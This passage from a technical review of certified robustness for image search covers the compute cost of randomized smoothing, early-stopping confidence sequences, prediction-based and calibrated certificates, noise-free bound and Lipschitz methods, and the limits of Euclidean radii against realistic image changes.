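The storage required depends on the score. A smoothed distance involves a square root, so the system cannot compute it from an average embedding and must keep the embedding of every noisy gallery copy. With 128 dimensions and four bytes per number, that takes about 51 gigabytes for 1,000 images. A system that ranks by average cosine similarity needs only the smoothed embedding g(c) of each image, which takes about half a megabyte for the same gallery.

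Wu and colleagues needed about three minutes to process 100,000 copies of one image on an Nvidia Tesla P40, or roughly 560 copies a second. At that speed, a gallery of 1,000 images takes 50 hours, and the 60,501 test images of Online Products would take about four months. Newer cards are much faster, but encoders are also larger. For GME-Qwen2-VL 2B, an encoder with two billion parameters, *Optimizing Certified Radius of Zero-shot Composed Image Retrieval via Text Guidance* reports about one minute per query with 1,000 copies on an Nvidia 3090, and ten times as long with 10,000. Part of that minute is spent optimising the noise, which requires computing a gradient for every copy and processing the copies one after another.

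### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

The retrieval papers save time only by drawing fewer copies. Work on classifiers offers other ways to save time, the simplest of which is to stop sampling once the answer is clear. In *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, Voráček (2024) tests only whether a vote is safe at one radius chosen in advance. Stopping early requires a confidence sequence, whose intervals stay valid however often one checks them, and Voráček constructs one in two ways.

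The first method gives the k-th check an error probability of α/(k(k + 1)), like the correction for Pautov and colleagues' batches, but checks only when the number of copies has doubled, after 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. This means only 17 checks for 100,000 copies, so even the last one gets a useful share of α, α/306.

The second method uses an imaginary betting game. For each possible vote share p, a gambler bets on whether the next noisy copy will get the winning label, at odds that are fair if p is the true share. In a fair game, the gambler's chance of ever multiplying their money by 1/α is at most α. If the gambler's money does grow that much, the system rules out p. The remaining values form the interval.

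On CIFAR-10, the betting method needed an average of 531 copies to decide whether an image was safe at radius 0.5, 2,169 at radius 1.25 and 2,130 at radius 2. The usual procedure draws 100,000. But the operator learns only whether the chosen radius holds. Measuring the vote share precisely still takes as many copies as before, and narrowing the interval to a width of 0.01 took almost 200,000 on average.

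Early stopping should also work for smoothed distances. Voráček's intervals are for yes-or-no votes, but the paper cites betting methods for values between 0 and 1, and Hoeffding's inequality also works with the doubling schedule. Suppose an operator wants to know whether gallery images at distances of 0.30 and 0.45 keep their order under perturbations of up to 0.1σ, half their true radius. With 1,000 gallery images and α = 0.01, the check after 8,192 copies would confirm it, provided the estimates are close to the true distances. The system also needs a limit on the number of copies, because a near-tie could keep it sampling indefinitely.

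### Replacing the samples with a prediction

*RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to predict the vote shares from the clean image alone. This network starts as a copy of the classifier and is trained on shares counted in advance from 10,000 noisy copies of each training image. Because its predictions can be too high, the researchers run the full noise sampling on held-out images and measure how far each prediction exceeds a lower bound on the true share. They choose an offset at least as large as this excess for all but a set fraction of the held-out images, and subtract it from every new prediction before computing the radius.

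After the preparation, one run replaces 10,000. On four image benchmarks, the share of images certified with the correct label stayed within 0.84 percentage points of the share under full sampling. After about 50,000 to 100,000 queries, the preparation has saved as much computation as it took.

The guarantee holds only on average over images, and in the main results it can fail for up to 25% of them. It also assumes that new images resemble the held-out ones, and an attacked image may not. The predictor is an undefended network, so an attacker can search for an alteration that makes it return a wrong label with a large radius.

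*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) gives an average guarantee that covers attacked images. Its method, ProxC, adds noise to the received image once and approves the classifier's label if the score for that label exceeds a threshold. An approval is false if an attack has changed the label. To set the threshold, the researchers run the full certificate on 200 to 500 unlabelled images. Only images that fail the certificate can lead to false approvals, so the researchers choose the lowest threshold that noisy copies of these images rarely pass.

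This rate must be below α on clean images, because an attack can raise it. By the half-space bound, if the clean rate is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ), no alteration of norm r can raise it above α. For α = 0.05 and σ = 0.5, the permitted clean rate is 2.7% at radius 0.14, 0.4% at 0.5 and 0.08% at 0.75. Establishing a rate of 0.08% would take about 1,200 calibration images, so the basic method has no results at radius 0.75. A variant that samples heavily during calibration does reach that radius.

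With a ResNet50 on ImageNet, ProxC approved 56% of images at radius 0.14, using 51 runs per image, 50 of them to find the majority label. The full certificate approved 70% with 2,000 runs. At radius 0.5, ProxC approved 29% and the full certificate 55%. A system can run the full certificate whenever ProxC does not approve an image, which recovers the lost approvals but raises the average to 829 runs per image at radius 0.14.

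Both papers test only classifiers. ProxC works with any yes-or-no certificate, so one could calibrate it with a certificate for rankings. But a 5% rate of false approvals would be far too high for rankings, because Kakizaki and colleagues certified at most 3% of bird and car queries for first place. False approvals could therefore outnumber correct ones.

### Certificates without noise

Kakizaki and colleagues also developed a certificate that needs no sampling. It gives the encoder a range for every pixel value and computes the range of possible outputs layer by layer. If a coordinate of the query's embedding must lie between 0.1 and 0.3, and the gallery image's coordinate is 0.6, the two differ by at least 0.3 and at most 0.5. Combining these limits over all coordinates gives lower and upper bounds on the distance, and counting pairs then bounds the rank as before.

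Computing the ranges for one image takes about as much computation as two extra encoder runs. A gallery of 1,000 images therefore requires the equivalent of about 1,003 runs against a query attack and 3,001 against a candidate attack. The search still uses plain distances, and the guarantee has no failure probability.

The ranges widen from layer to layer because the calculation lets all inputs of a layer take their worst values at once. Kakizaki and colleagues counter this with a training penalty on the gap between the bounds and the true distance. The penalty worked for a six-layer network and images of up to 32 × 32 pixels. With the deeper VGG network and 224 × 224 photographs of birds, training collapsed, and the encoder returned the same embedding for every image. Kakizaki and colleagues attribute this to very loose bounds, which made the penalty extremely large. A constant encoder reduces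 the penalty to zero but can't tell images apart, so it is useless for search.

Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, instead build an encoder that cannot change quickly. None of its layers can increase the distance between two inputs, so an alteration of norm r moves the embedding by at most r. They train it to imitate DreamSim, a measure of visual similarity that combines three large encoders, and then fine-tune it on human judgments of which of two pictures looks more like a third. If a and b are the embeddings of two gallery images and the query is more similar to a, their order is safe below

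R = (h(q)·a − h(q)·b) / ‖a − b‖.

This is the distance from the query's embedding to the plane equally far from a and b, as in the certificate for averaged embeddings, but without σ or sampling error. For similarities of 0.8 and 0.4, with a·b = 0.3, the radius is 0.34. A smoothed search with the same average similarities would need a σ of about 0.77 to give the same radius. Because the embeddings have length 1, the radius cannot exceed 1.

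A search with such an encoder takes no more computation than an ordinary one, and taking the smallest radius over all competitors certifies first place. Ghazanfari and colleagues report good accuracy on image retrieval, although they certify only the choice between two pictures. The method cannot protect an existing encoder such as CLIP, because every layer must satisfy the restriction, which also tends to lower accuracy. For ImageNet classification at radius 0.14, Zargarbashi and colleagues list a certified accuracy of 41.2% for LipNeXt-2B, the best restricted network in their comparison, and 56.1% for a smoothed ResNet50.

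### What a running search can certify

A certificate covers only the smoothed ranking, so it does not protect results served from the plain encoder, even if the operator computes radii with noise. It also gives no protection if the plain encoder picks a shortlist of a few hundred images and the smoothed score only reorders them, because an attack on the plain encoder can keep the right image off the shortlist.

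A deployed search system has to compute RetrievalGuard's margin from the label of the top result, because the query's true label is unavailable. Suppose a shopper photographs a chair and the top result is a lamp at distance 0.5, while the nearest image that isn't a lamp is a chair at distance 0.9. With the true label, the margin is −0.4 and the query gets no certificate. With the top result's label, the margin is 0.4 and the radius is 0.25σ, but the certificate only guarantees that the top result will still be a lamp if the photo is changed within that radius.

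The share of queries certified in this way is at least as high as certified recall because it also counts wrong results that are stable. The operator still needs a labeled test set to find out how many of the certified results are right.

If the gallery has no labels either, the operator can still certify ranks, because a rank tolerance doesn't depend on which images are correct matches. In all these cases, the result also holds for the original photograph only if any alteration was smaller than the radius, which the search cannot check.

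### Changes outside the radius

The radius limits the Euclidean norm of a change, which is a poor measure of how different two pictures look to a person. If neighbouring pixel values typically differ by five brightness steps, shifting a 224 × 224 colour photograph sideways by one pixel produces a change with a norm of about 7.6, many times the radii in the retrieval experiments. Crops and rotations usually produce even larger changes, and a sticker of 20 × 20 pixels can reach a norm of 35.

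*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) mentions other methods that certify robustness to a family of transformations chosen in advance. An image search could do this by averaging the distance over random rotation angles instead of random pixel noise. If the angles had a standard deviation of 20 degrees, gallery images at average distances of 0.30 and 0.45 would keep their order for rotations of up to 4 degrees. The certificate would cover only rotation, and it would have to allow for the small errors from rotating an image on a pixel grid.

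A certificate also assumes a fixed gallery, since a new image may lie closer to the query than the certified one. If the system has kept the query's noisy embeddings, comparing them with the new image takes only one more encoder run. New images are a bigger problem for protection against candidate attacks, which assumes that each gallery image lies within the radius of its original, because a dishonest seller can upload an entirely new picture that has no original. Kakizaki and colleagues add that shops keep adding products that may differ from the training images, and that the effect on their certificates is largely unexplored.

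For attacks that limit the change to each pixel value, the guarantee weakens as the resolution grows. If each of d pixel values can change by up to ε, the Euclidean norm of the whole change can reach ε√d. A Euclidean radius of R guarantees safety only up to ε = R/√d, or R/388 for a 224 × 224 colour image. Protecting against changes of eight brightness steps requires a radius of 12.2. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies give the same result, a vote certifies a radius of at most 3.81σ (at a failure probability of 0.001), so σ would have to be about 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

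No formula based on the vote share alone can solve this problem for Gaussian noise. The worst-case half-space can face the direction in which all pixel values change equally, and an attack in that direction succeeds as soon as its norm exceeds R. Similarly, for a p-norm with p above 2, the guaranteed size falls by a factor of d^(1/2 − 1/p). Wu and colleagues cite three papers on this "curse of dimensionality", one of which extends it to a large family of noise distributions. The same radius does apply to the sum of the absolute changes, because that sum is never smaller than the Euclidean norm.

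### Noise that follows real variation

Niazi and colleagues shape the noise to resemble natural differences between images. For each image, they find the 500 nearest images in a dataset and the directions in which these vary most, then draw noise only along those directions. The certified region is an ellipsoid that extends r√λ along a direction in which the neighbours have variance λ, where r is the usual radius σΦ⁻¹(pA).

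They used 100 test images from CelebA, a collection of portraits, to certify a classifier that detects smiles. At σ = 1, certified accuracy was 86% with the shaped noise and 45% with ordinary noise, which made the classifier give the same answer for every face. However, the two kinds of noise can differ in strength at the same σ. In one example, the shaped noise moved an internal representation of an ImageNet photograph by 5.15, while ordinary noise moved it by 90.27.

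The method gives up protection against arbitrary alterations, because its guarantee covers only changes that lie entirely within the directions determined by the neighbours. There are at most 500 of these directions, while a 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 dimensions. The certificate also uses the noise shape computed for the original image, even when the image is altered. A deployed search would compute the shape from the image it receives, which leaves the same gap as the noise optimised for composed retrieval.

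Niazi and colleagues test retrieval by adding noise to CLIP's embeddings of photographs and searching a set of captions, including misleading ones with security-related words inserted. At σ = 0.1, Recall@1 was 41.5% with the shaped noise and 3.1% with ordinary noise. They report no certified radii for this test, and a radius in embedding space would not protect against altered pixels, because a small change to the pixels can move the embedding a long way before the system adds the noise.
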